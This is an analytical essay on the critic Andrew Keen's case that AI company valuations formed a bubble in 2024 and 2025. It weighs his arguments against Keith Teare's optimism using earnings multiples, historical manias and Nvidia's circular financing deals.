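# Andrew Keen on the AI investment boom and the AI bubble, 2024 and 2025

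## Who Andrew Keen is and where he makes his case

Andrew Keen is a British-American writer, broadcaster and former internet entrepreneur who has criticised Silicon Valley for some twenty years. In 2024 and 2025 he argued that investors were paying too much for AI companies and that the boom would end badly. He made this case mostly on his interview show, *Keen On America*, and mostly in debate with Keith Teare, a start-up investor who joins him every week and is far more hopeful about the boom.

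### The terms of the argument

A bubble is a period in which prices rise far above what the assets' future profits can justify, and then fall. Nobody knows those profits during a boom, so well-informed people can look at the same prices and disagree about whether they are in a bubble. They can at least compare a company's price with its current profit and ask how much profits would have to grow to justify that price.

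A company's valuation is the price of the whole company. The stock market sets it for a listed company, and the latest investors set it for a private one. The earnings multiple is the valuation divided by yearly profit, so a company valued at $20 billion with profits of $1 billion a year has a multiple of 20. If those profits never grew, a buyer would need 20 years to recover the price. If they doubled, the same price would be 10 times earnings. The multiple can also fall because investors decide to pay less for the same profits. If they will pay only 10 times earnings instead of 20, the company loses half its valuation even though its profits haven't changed. The multiple is meaningless for a company that loses money, so investors usually compare its valuation with its revenue instead.

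Private valuations need extra care because they rest on the sale of a small share of the company. SignalRank, Teare's investment firm, gave an ordinary example in *Why our access is improving* (2025), in which a company priced at $2 billion before a funding round can raise $100 million by selling about 5% of its shares. The price the new investors pay for that 5% is then used to value the other 95%, which nobody has offered to buy.

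Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, in this case mainly data centres and AI chips. The company pays at once, but accountants spread the cost over the years it expects to use the asset. A firm that buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years deducts about $2 billion a year from its profits. So in the early years of a building boom, profits can look healthier than cash flow, and their accuracy depends heavily on whether the chips stay useful for as long as expected.

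### From Audiocafe to the books

Keen taught modern history and politics at universities in Massachusetts before he went into business. In 1995 he founded Audiocafe.com, one of the earliest digital music sites, with funding from Intel and the German software company SAP. It closed in April 2000. That month the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American stock index, fell 25% in one week, according to The History of the Web, and over the next few years it lost about 80% of its value.

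Keen has been frank about his part in the internet boom of the 1990s. His first book begins with what he calls a confession, in a chapter that the bookseller Powell's carries as *The Great Seduction*. He wrote that he had sold the dream along with everyone else during this first internet gold rush: "I seduced investors and I almost became rich." He dated his change of mind to a two-day camp for technologists in September 2004, hosted by the publisher Tim O'Reilly. The campers were celebrating the internet's return under the name Web 2.0, meaning sites whose users supply the content. Keen wrote that they were convinced the exuberance was not irrational this time, but he plainly disagreed.

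Keen gave his fullest verdict on the crash in *Web 2.0 Is Reminiscent Of Marx*, an essay for *The Weekly Standard* in February 2006. He wrote that when the bubble popped, a few people lost a lot of money and many people lost a little, "But nothing really changed." The big media companies stayed big, he said, and almost everything else except Amazon and eBay withered away. The former founder thought Web 2.0 was far more dangerous than the crash because it was working. Apple, Google and Craigslist were changing habits and draining revenue from newspapers and record labels. The passage also bears on his later argument about AI, because in it Keen separates the price of a technology from its effect on society. Amazon survived a crash that took four-fifths off the index, and by 2015 Keen was complaining that it had become a monopolist.

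Four books followed, each directed at a promise.

- *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007) attacks the promise that Web 2.0 would democratise culture; in Keen's account free amateur content ruins the professionals who made culture worth having, and blurs the line between truth and opinion.
- *Digital Vertigo* (2012) takes on social media's promise of connection and claims that people who share everything online lose their privacy and forget who they are.
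- *The Internet Is Not the Answer* (2015) disputes the promise of shared wealth: the networked economy, Keen argues, enriches a tiny elite, creates monopolies and hollows out the middle class.
- *How to Fix the Future* (2018) rejects the idea that technology companies will repair the damage themselves and proposes five remedies, namely regulation, competitive innovation, education, consumer choice and social responsibility.

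The third book comes closest to economics. In an interview published by the Oklahoma radio station KGOU, Keen compared the digital economy to a lottery in which anyone can buy a ticket but only one buyer in a million wins. He also said that giving services away free was a business model that "doesn't really work", and that he was not disillusioned with the internet, only with the claims of its early evangelists. The fourth book, *How to Fix the Future* (Keen, 2018), is more constructive and looks for working examples from Estonia to Korea. In Literary Hub's *How Do We Ever Escape Surveillance Capitalism?*, he added that no single tool would be enough, "certainly no new technology like AI or blockchain".

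Critics have long complained about Keen's handling of evidence. Kirkus Reviews (2012) found *Digital Vertigo* "tiresome and scattershot" and objected that Keen relied on provocative statements with little support, such as the claim that an app for sharing one's reading would herald "the end of solitary thought". O'Reilly, whose camp had provoked Keen's criticism, said in a 2008 documentary that Keen was looking for an angle to sell a book. Philips (2014), in *An internet to love and hate*, a review for *Fortune*, observed that Keen had turned the Audiocafe experience into a career on the technology industry's speaking circuit. Scepticism is part of how he earns his living, which gives O'Reilly's charge some weight, though Teare has a rather larger interest on the other side.

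### The show and its weekly guest

Keen's show began on the technology news site TechCrunch in 2010. By April 2026 it had nearly 2,900 episodes, according to Keen's own description of *Keen On America*. It is a daily interview programme on politics, history, economics and technology, so AI finance is only a small part of it. He has always interviewed insiders as well as critics. Worth magazine's list of his earlier interviews includes one from December 2014 with the venture capitalist Tim Draper, who later invested in Teare's firm.

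Keen discusses the AI boom most regularly in the weekly episode based on *That Was The Week*, Teare's newsletter about technology, start-ups and venture investing. Teare writes an editorial and selects the week's articles, and Keen questions him about both. So Teare sets the agenda and does most of the talking, while Keen tends to express his own opinions as objections.

Teare is an English-American entrepreneur who helped found Easynet, an early British internet provider, and RealNames, an internet addressing company that shut down in 2002. He was also Michael Arrington's business partner when Arrington started TechCrunch. Both regulars on the weekly show therefore built companies in the dot-com years that did not outlast that period. Teare and Keen have long disagreed on friendly terms. Teare endorsed *The Internet Is Not the Answer* while telling readers that, like him, they might "find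 much to disagree with". According to the notes for another episode of Keen On America, the two men do not always agree about the need to regulate Big Tech, but both want progressives to drop their nostalgia for the industrial twentieth century.

Teare has a professional interest in the boom as the founder and chief executive of SignalRank, a Palo Alto firm that buys stakes in start-ups at Series B, the funding round that usually follows seed and Series A. It sells wealthy investors shares in the resulting portfolio, which it calls an index of "high-growth AI and technology companies", and hopes eventually to list the index for the general public. SignalRank had made 35 such investments in two years, according to its press release in Finance Magnates, *SignalRank Announces v4 of Investment Selection Model* (2025), and its holdings included the AI companies Mercor and Together AI. The firm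 reported that each dollar invested in 2023 had become $1.26, and each dollar from 2024 had become $1.20. These were paper gains on mostly private holdings, which the firm cautioned in the same release may be hard to sell.

Teare's financial interest in AI goes beyond owning some shares, because his business, SignalRank, benefits directly from bigger AI funding rounds and would be hurt by a collapse in them. Early investors in a start-up often have the right to buy enough new shares in each later round to keep their percentage stake, but many lack the cash. SignalRank supplies it and leaves them 20% of any profit. In 2025 SignalRank explained that AI companies were attracting ever more capital, and that their growing rounds left more room for existing investors to use those rights.

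Teare does not hide this interest. The show's biographies name him as SignalRank's chief executive, and Keen has mentioned Draper's investment on air. The interest does not refute anything Teare says, and someone who watches hundreds of start-ups raise money probably knows things that Keen does not. But it is a reason to prefer his checkable figures to his general confidence. In late November, Teare (2025) summed up the boom in *That Was The Week* as a new industrial stack and "not a software bubble". He was less optimistic in the same notes about his own trade, venture capital, which he said was crowding into fewer funds and fewer companies and creating a liquidity trap, where investors cannot easily turn their holdings back into cash.

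### How far to trust the show notes

Keen has not written a book about the AI boom, so readers have to piece together his case from recordings and show notes, the text published with each episode. In 2023, the notes for Keen On America's regular episode with Teare consisted of a single sentence naming the week's topics, followed by biographies. Notes from early 2024 could be just as brief. Those for *How Tucker Carlson's Putin interview captures today's "new, new media" revolution* have one sentence about the conversation, which gives Teare's opinion. By 2025, many episodes came with a longer introduction and a numbered list of takeaways, and some with a full transcript.

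An introduction in which Keen speaks in the first person is the best short evidence of what he thinks. The takeaways are much weaker evidence, because they often summarise Teare or another guest without naming him, and they may not be in Keen's own words. In the episode of 15 February 2025, while he and Teare were discussing which jobs AI would eliminate, Keen said he was using AI "more and more to summarize these conversations" and did not need a large editorial staff (transcript in Keen On America, 2025). He did not specify which parts of the notes he meant.

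The first takeaway from that episode credits a speech by the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, with prompting European regulators to pull back, and gives the European Union's decision to drop its AI liability directive as an example. Teare had admired the speech, but when Keen raised those policy changes, Teare replied that he "wouldn't give too much credit just to the speech", which he saw as a symptom of a wider change of mood. Keen doubted that there had been such a change outside Palo Alto, but the list of takeaways omits his doubt.

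The financial items similarly lost their qualifications. According to one takeaway, the valuation of Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, jumped from $2 billion to $39 billion. Teare did say that, but Keen, who had confused Figure with a rival, had mentioned only talks about new funding at almost $40 billion, not a settled valuation. Another item cites projections that the AI company Anthropic would reach $34.5 billion in revenue by 2027 but omits Keen's comment that the figure was "of course, speculative." Anyone who took the list for Keen's opinions would think he was more impressed by the boom than he sounded.

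Transcripts are better, but they exist for only some episodes and contain errors too. In the February transcript, SignalRank becomes "Single Rank" and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek becomes "DeepSea". Those errors are easy to spot, but in an exchange about self-driving cars, what is evidently Teare's reply appears under Keen's name as part of Keen's remark. It is therefore best to check any surprising sentence from either man against the audio.

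Keen also tends to argue by asking questions when he interviews people. He asked whether Elon Musk's bid of about $100 billion for the non-profit arm of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was "froth" or something that would matter in the long run. A few minutes earlier, he had asked whether a robot company's price of almost $40 billion showed that the AI revolution was no longer just theory. He sounded sceptical when he asked about Musk's bid and convinced when he asked about the robot company, but he may have held neither view.

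## June 2024 to July 2025: from doubting AI's usefulness to fearing its effects

### "Not very much"

In his notes to the episode of 30 June 2024, Keen asked what AI was good for, and suspected that the current answer was "not very much". He was broadening a question about AI search from an article in Vox, an American news site, that Teare had linked to. Keen also complained of ridiculous valuations and of childish promises from Silicon Valley's "AI priesthood".

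Keen reported that even Teare, usually "the most bullish of tech bulls", acknowledged that AI start-ups were overvalued. Teare's newsletter that week, *Is There an AI Bubble?*, concedes less. He agreed there was a bubble in the sense that well-informed investors were bidding up the prices of the same few companies. But he thought this was rational, because the whole planet was about to start using AI and a stake would eventually be worth far more than it cost now. He therefore thought prices were high but not too high, which on the usual definition amounts to denying that there was a bubble.

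His figures came from Peter Walker of Carta, a company that keeps shareholder records for start-ups. Walker looked at Series A rounds for companies that sell software by subscription, many of them now AI companies. The median valuation before the new investment rose about 69%, from $26 million in the first half of 2019 to $44 million in the first half of 2024. At the 95th percentile, where a company is valued higher than 95% of its peers, it more than doubled, from $96 million to $203 million. Investors clearly favoured some companies over others, but these figures can't show whether the high valuations were justified, because herd behaviour and sound bets on a few future giants would both raise the top of the range.

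Keen doubted AI's usefulness as well as the valuations of AI companies. An overvalued start-up can eventually justify its valuation if customers want its product, but not if the product has little use. He offered little support for his doubt about usefulness. AI search is only one application, and programmers were already paying for AI coding assistants in 2024.

Many people were saying similar things that summer, and the Felder Report (2024), an investment newsletter, collected several of their views in mid-July. The venture capital firm Sequoia had suggested that the AI bubble was reaching a tipping point, and the bank Goldman Sachs had made a similar point. The technology investor Roger McNamee thought the evidence pointed more to a scam than to the next big thing. Daniel (2024), in *AI is effectively ‘useless’*, reported a market analyst's warning of a "fake it till you make it" bubble.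 The venture capitalist Bill Gurley, also quoted in the Felder Report, had a narrower objection. He saw much more potential in small, cheap models than in the huge ones that the big technology companies were paying for. He doubted that the biggest spenders would profit from AI, not that it was useful.

### Cars and the Great Crash

A week later Keen and Teare compared the AI boom with Wall Street's enthusiasm for cars in the 1920s, a decade Keen discussed again in late 2025. Teare argued that stock market booms always rest on some new technological reality. Keen feared this one would end in an economic catastrophe like the Great Crash of 1929.

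Both could be right. *What Is The Relationship Between Tech Innovation And Investor Euphoria*, by the fund manager Brent Johnson in August 2024, gives a bearish but useful account of the car boom. Ford's production methods made cars affordable, which increased demand for steel, rubber and oil. Investors hoping for the next big success then put money into weaker manufacturers such as Durant Motors, and by the late 1920s the industry could make more cars than people would buy. The Dow Jones index took 25 years to pass its 1929 peak, even though the car changed the world. Teare's reply therefore explains why booms begin, but it would not have helped an investor who bought shares in 1929.

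The catastrophe Keen described would also require heavy debt. Many investors in the 1920s had bought shares on margin (with borrowed money), so falling prices forced them to sell, which pushed prices down further. Without much borrowing, a crash can stay largely inside the stock market. The dotcom crash, for example, accompanied only a mild American recession. To show that a fall in AI shares could lead to a second Great Crash, Keen would have had to show that lenders were heavily exposed too, but he did not try to do so in his introduction that July.

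### Are there bubbles at all?

Keen had been more generous in the spring. His notes to an episode about whether economic bubbles even exist are undated, but they cover bubbles and China's new appetite for innovation, as does Teare's editorial *When is a Bubble not a Bubble?* (That Was The Week, 2024). An episode list (That Was The Week, 2024) dates the editorial to 5 April, so the conversation almost certainly took place within a few days of then, about twelve weeks before the "not very much" remark.

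Teare argued that all bubbles reflect innovation and promise, even if people lose money on tulips or dotcoms. Keen joked that his friend had yet to meet a bubble he wouldn't invest in, but granted that the argument "probably does make sense" for AI, which many sceptics were dismissing as more techno-babble. By the end of June, Keen sounded like one of those sceptics.

Teare had also shifted a little. In the April editorial, he thought the first-quarter venture figures suggested there was no bubble, and only Amazon's multi-billion-dollar investment in Anthropic stood out. By June, when he had Walker's valuation figures, his answer was yes and no. Keen gave no comparable reason for changing his mind.

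Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "bubble". The dotcom boom was a bubble if judged by prices and profits, however much promise it contained, but Teare treats the word as an insult to the technology. A weaker version of his claim, that real inventions often lie behind the wildest prices, has decent support. Capital Gains, a newsletter by the investor Byrne Hobart, includes 1901, 1929, the late 1960s, 2000 and 2021 among the great peaks in share valuations. Bets on new technology partly drove all of them, but prices fell afterwards.

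### Who pays for a useful bubble

Hobart's argument is better than Teare's because he can admit the losses. Keen interviewed him in Austin in December 2024, a few weeks after the publication of *Boom* (Hobart and Huber, 2024), which argues that transformative progress comes from the same dynamics that govern financial bubbles. Hobart and Huber start from the view that America has invented too little of importance since the 1970s. If so, Hobart told Keen, people might welcome bubbles such as the AI craze.

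He was borrowing from Carlota Perez, an economic historian who divides technological revolutions into two periods. In the first, speculators pour money into a new technology and build far more of its infrastructure than anybody can yet use profitably. After a crash, the rest of the economy spends a longer period learning to use what they built. Overconfidence helps in the first period because the investments depend on one another. A chip factory makes money only if somebody builds data centres, and data centres make money only if somebody writes software that people want. Cautious investors would each wait for the others, but if they all lose their caution at once, they all build, and some of their optimism turns out to be justified.

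Some of the leading examples in *Boom* fit this poorly. US taxpayers funded the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, so no shareholders had to lose their savings. Those cases support spending heavily on a single goal, but they are weaker evidence that a society needs a stock market mania to do it.

The British railway mania of the 1840s is a closer match. In Excess Returns' *Edward Chancellor on AI, Capital Cycles, and Gold*, Chancellor, a historian of financial speculation, explained that several companies would build lines between the same two places, which made each line less profitable. Railway shares lost about 60% of their value. Yet the investment was good for the economy over the next 20 or 30 years, and anyone who bought railway shares in 1850, after the bubble burst, did well.

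If Hobart is right, people who invest near the top lose money on progress that benefits everyone else. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and goes bankrupt, and a new owner buys it for $3 billion. The new owner can charge much lower prices and still earn a good return. Customers benefit, but the original investors lose $7 billion. In an AI crash, those investors would include late buyers of private shares and anyone whose pension fund holds the big technology companies, along with lenders if the builders had borrowed. Teare's firm, which buys into young start-ups, could gain or lose depending on when it sells.

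The economic historian Liaquat Ahamed later turned this into practical advice in Keen On America's *Around the World in One Long Depression*: "Be optimistic about the boom, but don't buy the stock." But some bubbles leave little behind. Verjee, another later guest, told Keen that the dotcom bubble created lasting value through companies such as Amazon and PayPal, while the telecoms bubble of the same years destroyed far more wealth through fraud. Hobart's case is also weaker for AI than for railways, because track lasts for decades and AI chips may be out of date in a few years. The buyer of a failed data centre would still get a useful building and power connection, but many of the chips would be ageing.

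### DeepSeek and the price of AI

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known in the West, released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a fraction of the cost. Keen wrote in *Why we need some Sputnik Thinking on Wealth Redistribution* that it seemed to have "radically undercut the value" of heavily funded companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Teare disagreed, saying that a start-up like DeepSeek was probably bound to turn AI into a commodity but that OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their value. He expected Meta and Alphabet, which were struggling to make money from AI, to suffer instead.

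That is an odd place to expect the damage. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so a cheap rival threatens their main product. Meta and Alphabet earn most of their money from advertising and could use cheaper models to cut their own costs. Teare's forecast makes more sense if customers will pay extra for the best model or for an app they already know.

After DeepSeek, Keen could have made a stronger argument about valuations than any he had used in 2024. He could have argued, much as Gurley had, that AI might be enormously useful and still earn its makers very little, because competitors keep cutting prices. Instead, he wrote that America needed "Sputnik thinking" about redistributing wealth, and took up Bill Gates's call for a tax on robots to fund a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. That proposal assumes AI is useful enough to replace workers, whereas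 Keen had earlier doubted its usefulness.

On 15 February he called DeepSeek a "one-week wonder" because Teare's newsletter no longer had headlines about it. Teare believed the news had led American companies to speed up their plans, and Keen accepted that it seemed to have stimulated change (transcript in Keen On America). The headlines were a poor guide to DeepSeek's importance, because if it had shown how to make good models cheaply, its competitors could go on using the lesson long after the press lost interest.

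### "Scale or starve"

Keen alternated between doubting AI's usefulness and fearing its effects. In the autumn of 2024, after OpenAI raised $6.5 billion, he worried that a single AI company might come to control an entire technology stack and end economic competition. He was treating AI as a powerful product, yet in his review of the year a few months later, he wrote that for mainstream users like himself AI had "remained an abstract promise".

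The mid-2025 review, from about the beginning of July, expressed much less doubt about the technology. Teare argued that 2025 was the year AI went from promise to reality and companies had to grow very large to survive. According to the takeaways in Keen On America (2025), five firms were now taking 80% of venture capital and Meta was offering individual AI experts deals worth $100 million. Keen disagreed with Teare about jobs. He wrote that over the next couple of decades, tens of millions of people would lose their jobs and careers to AI, and most would not find other work. He called Teare's age of abundance a myth, changed the slogan "scale or die" to "scale or starve", and expected the crisis to arrive around 2030.

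He cited no study for this and did not say whether he meant America or the world. Twenty million jobs would be about one in eight American jobs, but well under 1% of jobs worldwide.

The forecast is also hard to reconcile with what he had written a year earlier, since a technology of little use could not put tens of millions of people out of work. Keen can partly defend himself because his June 2024 answer was the "current" one, and AI improved a good deal in the following year. But the change complicates his case about the bubble, since a technology that could replace so many workers might be very profitable. Suppose AI did the work of 20 million people who each earned $50,000 a year. Their employers would save $1 trillion a year in wages. If the employers paid a quarter of that to AI companies, those companies would take in $250 billion a year, and many of the valuations Keen found ridiculous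 in 2024 would look cheap.

Employers might pay much less than a quarter, however. If competition between AI companies cut prices until employers paid only 3% of the saving, revenue would be $30 billion, but the same workers would still lose their jobs. The money could also come too late for investors who had paid for it in advance. Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate who has long warned about automation, likewise distinguishes AI's valuations from its effect on society in *So . . . is AI a Bubble?* He thinks the valuations are almost certainly a bubble and the effect on society probably isn't.

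Only Keen's scepticism about money survives. He can still doubt that AI companies will earn enough, or soon enough, to justify their valuations, and that ordinary people will share in the gains. But he cannot consistently suspect that AI is useless and forecast mass unemployment. Without that suspicion, he needs another reason why the companies that replace all those workers won't get rich. DeepSeek suggested one, but he had lost interest in it by the middle of February.

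### Fifteen trillion dollars

Teare's forecasts, by contrast, were rising. In a 2023 episode, he told Keen that he suspected OpenAI would be worth $5 trillion by 2028. In Keen On's *Tech Insider Claims OpenAI Will Be Worth $10 Trillion*, from about the end of July 2025, he predicted $10 trillion for OpenAI and $5 trillion for Anthropic. Keen asked whether he had gone "totally bonkers". The older forecast is more useful because it has a deadline, whereas the new one was for "soon", or "in a few years" in Keen's paraphrase.

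Keen objected that $15 trillion was more than the yearly output of any country except the United States and China. But this compares the price of whole companies with one year of a country's output. The earnings multiple is a fairer test. At 20 times earnings, companies worth $15 trillion need combined profits of $750 billion a year.

The takeaways from the July review put OpenAI's revenue at $14 billion a year, which was probably a little high, since Fortune (2025) still reported about $13 billion in November. Anthropic's revenue was running at $9 billion a year by the end of 2025, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026), and would have been lower in July.

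| | Teare's forecast | Yearly profit needed at a multiple of 20 | Yearly revenue, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 trillion | $500 billion | about $13 billion |
| Anthropic | $5 trillion | $250 billion | about $9 billion |
| Together | $15 trillion | $750 billion | about $22 billion |

The total in the last column is rough because Anthropic's figure is 28 days of revenue multiplied by 13 and because, as Evans notes, Anthropic counts its sales before paying its partners, while OpenAI counts them afterwards. Still, the profit that Teare's forecast requires is about 34 times the two companies' combined revenue. When an interviewer suggested that OpenAI's revenue might pass $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Sam Altman, its chief executive, replied, "How about '27?" Even $100 billion in revenue would be only a fifth of the profit that a $10 trillion OpenAI would need.

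Investors might accept a higher multiple, and at 40 times earnings the profit needed falls to $375 billion. But they would pay that much only if they expected profits to keep growing quickly, and these profits would already be enormous. Competition is also a problem for Teare, because it usually reduces profits. One takeaway from the same episode was that the market had room for several giants, with Chinese models becoming serious contenders.

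If the two companies kept a quarter of their revenue as profit, they would need annual sales of $3 trillion to earn $750 billion. Starting from $22 billion, they would reach that in about four and a half years if sales tripled every year, or in about seven if sales doubled. Companies can grow that fast for a while. Evans reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by May 2026, five times its level at the end of 2025. For Teare to be right, both companies would have to keep growing at roughly that pace until their combined sales were about twice those of Walmart and Amazon combined.

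## August to December 2025: the $3 trillion argument and the wider speculation

### Gary Marcus after GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a model Altman had talked up for months. Evans (2025), in *17 August 2025*, saw the same steady improvement as in the previous two or three years. He thought people felt let down mainly because of the name, and because Altman and others at OpenAI had talked so loosely about superintelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had long argued that bigger language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. In *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, he called GPT-5 "an immense disappointment" and recalled questioning the economics of such models in 2023.

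Introducing an episode about Marcus's 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*, Keen wrote that few AI experts had been as outspoken or prescient as Marcus. Marcus returned around 28 August 2025 and this time said a good deal about money. According to the notes in Keen On America, OpenAI had just taken in $1 billion in revenue in a month, a record, but was losing about $1 billion a month and had enough cash for another 6 to 18 months.

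At that rate of loss, OpenAI would have had between $6 billion and $18 billion in the bank. The estimate shows how long the company could last if it raised no more money and changed nothing, so it is not a forecast of bankruptcy. With a valuation of $300 billion, OpenAI could raise $10 billion by selling a little over 3% of its shares. Its survival therefore depended on keeping investors' confidence, which it had for the time being. RocaNews' *Will the Bubble Ever Burst?* cites a Financial Times analysis that put OpenAI's valuation at $500 billion later that year.

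Marcus also feared that trouble at one company would spread. If OpenAI or another big customer bought fewer chips from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, Nvidia's shares would fall and the pension funds that held them would lose money. The notes give Nvidia's value as $5 trillion, but it was about $4.4 trillion on the day and did not reach $5 trillion until the end of October.

That error does little harm to the argument, but the notes need more support for the word "devastate", which they apply to pension funds. Nvidia made up about 8% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A pension fund with half its money in the index would have had 4% of its assets in Nvidia, and would have lost 2% if Nvidia's shares had halved. For a much larger loss, other shares would have had to fall too. They might well have fallen, because the prices of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon also reflected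 investors' expectations for AI. Wu (2025), in *Caution and Opportunity*, attributed nearly all GDP growth in the first half of 2025 to AI investment. That probably overstates the economy's dependence on AI, since much of the equipment was imported and imports do not add to GDP, but a sudden halt in building would still have hurt the wider economy.

At the end of August, David Temkin, who publishes a sceptical magazine written by technology insiders, told Keen that AI was a step change comparable to the smartphone, but he thought it would probably crash before it succeeded, as the internet had.

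Around December, Keen called Marcus's warnings "eerily accurate" and described 2025 as the year Marcus had scripted in 2024. The warnings concerned the limits of language models, OpenAI's bubbly economics and the hype about artificial general intelligence. Marcus had a fair claim to be right about the hype, since Altman had toned down his promises. The verdict on OpenAI was premature, because the 18 months from late August 2025 would not end until February 2027, and investors now valued the company more highly than when Marcus spoke. One disappointing release also could not establish how far language models would progress, and they improved considerably in 2026.

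### Three trillion dollars

Teare took the opposite view on 12 September. The Economist had asked what would happen if the world's $3 trillion investment in AI went wrong, and he replied that it couldn't and was "predestined" to succeed. Keen answered in *Rational Exuberance* that this sort of argument amounted to "about $3 trillion worth of madness".

Teare expected AI to add $20 trillion to the world's yearly output by 2035. The notes multiply this by 20 to get $400 trillion in company value, which makes $3 trillion look small. But 20 is an earnings multiple, which applies to profit, and most output goes to wages, taxes and replacing worn-out equipment. If a tenth of the extra output became profit, that would be $2 trillion a year, and the same multiple would give $40 trillion. On that assumption, the notes' figure is ten times too high. It is also well over twice the value of all the world's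 listed companies at the time.

Teare could accept the correction and still point out that $40 trillion is 13 times the investment. But most of that $40 trillion might go to the companies that use AI and to their customers, rather than to the investors who paid for the data centres. Suppose those investors wanted 10% a year on their $3 trillion, or $300 billion. If half the money had gone on chips that lasted five years, replacing them would cost another $300 billion a year. The investors would then need about $600 billion a year from customers, after paying for electricity and staff.

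The $600 billion is only 3% of the $20 trillion Teare forecast, which is the best argument for his case. If AI adds that much output, its builders need to capture only a small share of it. But they would need the $600 billion by about 2030, while the first chips were still useful, and Teare's forecast was for 2035.

In The Felder Report's *How do you measure a bubble?* (2025), the journalist Derek Thompson compares projected American AI capital spending of over $500 billion in 2026 and 2027 with the $12 billion a year that American consumers were spending on AI services. He likens the first figure to the economy of Singapore and the second to that of Somalia. The contrast is a little unfair because it leaves out business customers, who buy a large share of AI services. But even with business customers included, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was only about $22 billion a year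 in late 2025. The projections also undercut Teare's claim that the investment had "already been made", since much of the money was still unspent in September 2025 and companies could have changed their minds.

Teare also imagined economic growth of 20% a year, which does not fit his forecast of an added $20 trillion over ten years. World output was about $115 trillion in 2025, so adding $20 trillion would take less than two percentage points of extra growth a year. At 20% growth, the world would add $23 trillion in the first year and produce six times as much after ten. The $20 trillion forecast is optimistic but open to debate, whereas no large economy has ever sustained 20% growth.

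Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, would have doubted even the lower figure. In an episode from about 19 September, he told Keen that computers and the internet had done surprisingly little for productivity, even allowing for a lag like the four decades electricity took to have its full effect (notes in Keen On America). He expected AI to disappoint too, because it mostly makes existing work easier, whereas the great booms of the past came from new industries such as cars. If he is right, Teare's $20 trillion will arrive late or not at all. But Frey was talking about the AI of 2025, and it is hard to tell early on which industries a technology will create.

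Teare also argued that AI as a whole was "failure-proof" because trained models would keep their value after a bankruptcy, a defence that did not depend on growth forecasts. He accepted that particular companies might fail, and named Perplexity, an AI search firm valued at $20 billion. He compared AI to the Channel Tunnel, which survived the financial collapse of the company behind it and eventually thrived.

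The tunnel opened in 1994 and should carry trains for the rest of the century, but a trained model loses much of its value as soon as a competitor releases a better or cheaper one, as DeepSeek's release showed in January. A model also needs expensive, short-lived chips to run. Teare's example also weakens the case for investing, since the tunnel's original shareholders lost nearly everything.

Useful infrastructure does not protect the financial system either. The Daily Star's *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble* puts the average fall in railway shares after the British railway mania at 85% by January 1850, against Chancellor's 60%, and says the mania contributed to a banking crisis in 1847. In the United States, railway companies laid some 30,000 miles of track between 1865 and 1873, which helped the country overtake Britain. But in September 1873 Jay Cooke & Company, a bank heavily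 involved in railway finance, failed and set off a panic. So Teare may be right that the technology will survive, and Marcus may also be right that one failure can spread.

### Circular financing

Ten days after that conversation, Nvidia announced a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use the money to build data centres full of Nvidia's chips. This is circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, quoted a New Street Research estimate that Nvidia would receive $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments for every $10 billion it invested in OpenAI.

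The arrangement can make sense. Nvidia gets a stake in a fast-growing company and a large order, and the other $25 billion in New Street's estimate has to come from OpenAI's customers, lenders or other investors. Nvidia's backing also makes borrowing cheaper. Start-ups had been paying as much as 15% interest on loans for data centres, while a company like Microsoft might pay 6% to 9%. With Nvidia behind them, OpenAI and CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, could borrow at rates closer to Microsoft's. An analyst compared this to asking your parents to co-sign a mortgage.

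But some of the loops ran directly between Nvidia and its customers. Nvidia owned about 7% of CoreWeave, which had spent roughly $7.5 billion on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia had promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of any computing capacity CoreWeave could not sell. Lambda, a smaller rival, had bought Nvidia chips with borrowed money, using the chips themselves as security. Nvidia then agreed to rent 10,000 of them back for $1.3 billion over four years. Such a sale is weak evidence that anyone outside the loop wants to use the chips.

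The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is an uncomfortable precedent. Equipment makers such as Cisco, Nortel and Lucent lent their customers the money to buy equipment. By the time the bubble burst, the five largest had extended financing worth 123% of their combined earnings. Many customers then went bankrupt, so the equipment makers lost both their loans and their future sales. Kahn thought only a relatively small share of Nvidia's revenue depended on such deals in September 2025. He also warned that the new leases with OpenAI would leave Nvidia with the chips if demand fell short.

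Jacob Ward, a technology journalist, raised the subject with Keen at the end of September. According to Keen On America, Ward thought the Nvidia deal created dangerous loops in which AI companies were in effect investing in themselves, and that a collapse could bring down the broader economy. He was right about the loops, but whether they could do that much damage depends on how much borrowing is involved, and the notes don't include a figure for that.

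More deals followed within a fortnight. Evans (2025), in *12 October 2025*, described an agreement in which OpenAI would buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, and receive the right to up to 10% of AMD's shares. AMD was thus paying its customer in shares, which amounts to a very large discount. Evans noted that both this deal and Nvidia's depended on many targets and would proceed in stages, so the headline figures were not money already spent.

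On 10 October Sangeet Paul Choudary, who writes about the economics of technology platforms, told Keen that these circular deals were propping up valuations and that a correction was "long overdue". He also gave Keen the argument he had needed since DeepSeek, that AI models were turning into a commodity, so the profits would go to Nvidia, which sells the chips, and to companies such as Microsoft and Google, which already have business customers. OpenAI, in the middle, risked becoming "the Cisco of this revolution". Cisco's equipment kept running the internet after 2000, but the company's shares lost more than four-fifths of their value.

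Two days later, Keen wrote that the bubble would obviously burst and that only how it would burst was in doubt. He thought Altman was trying to be the gambler, the owner of the slot machine and the house all at once, by tying so many companies to OpenAI that no government could let it fail. Keen expected a rescue like the bank bailouts of 2008, in which investors would keep the gains and taxpayers would cover the losses. He returned to the theme in his *Keen On* notes of 9 November, which he wrote during a public argument over whether OpenAI was too big to fail.

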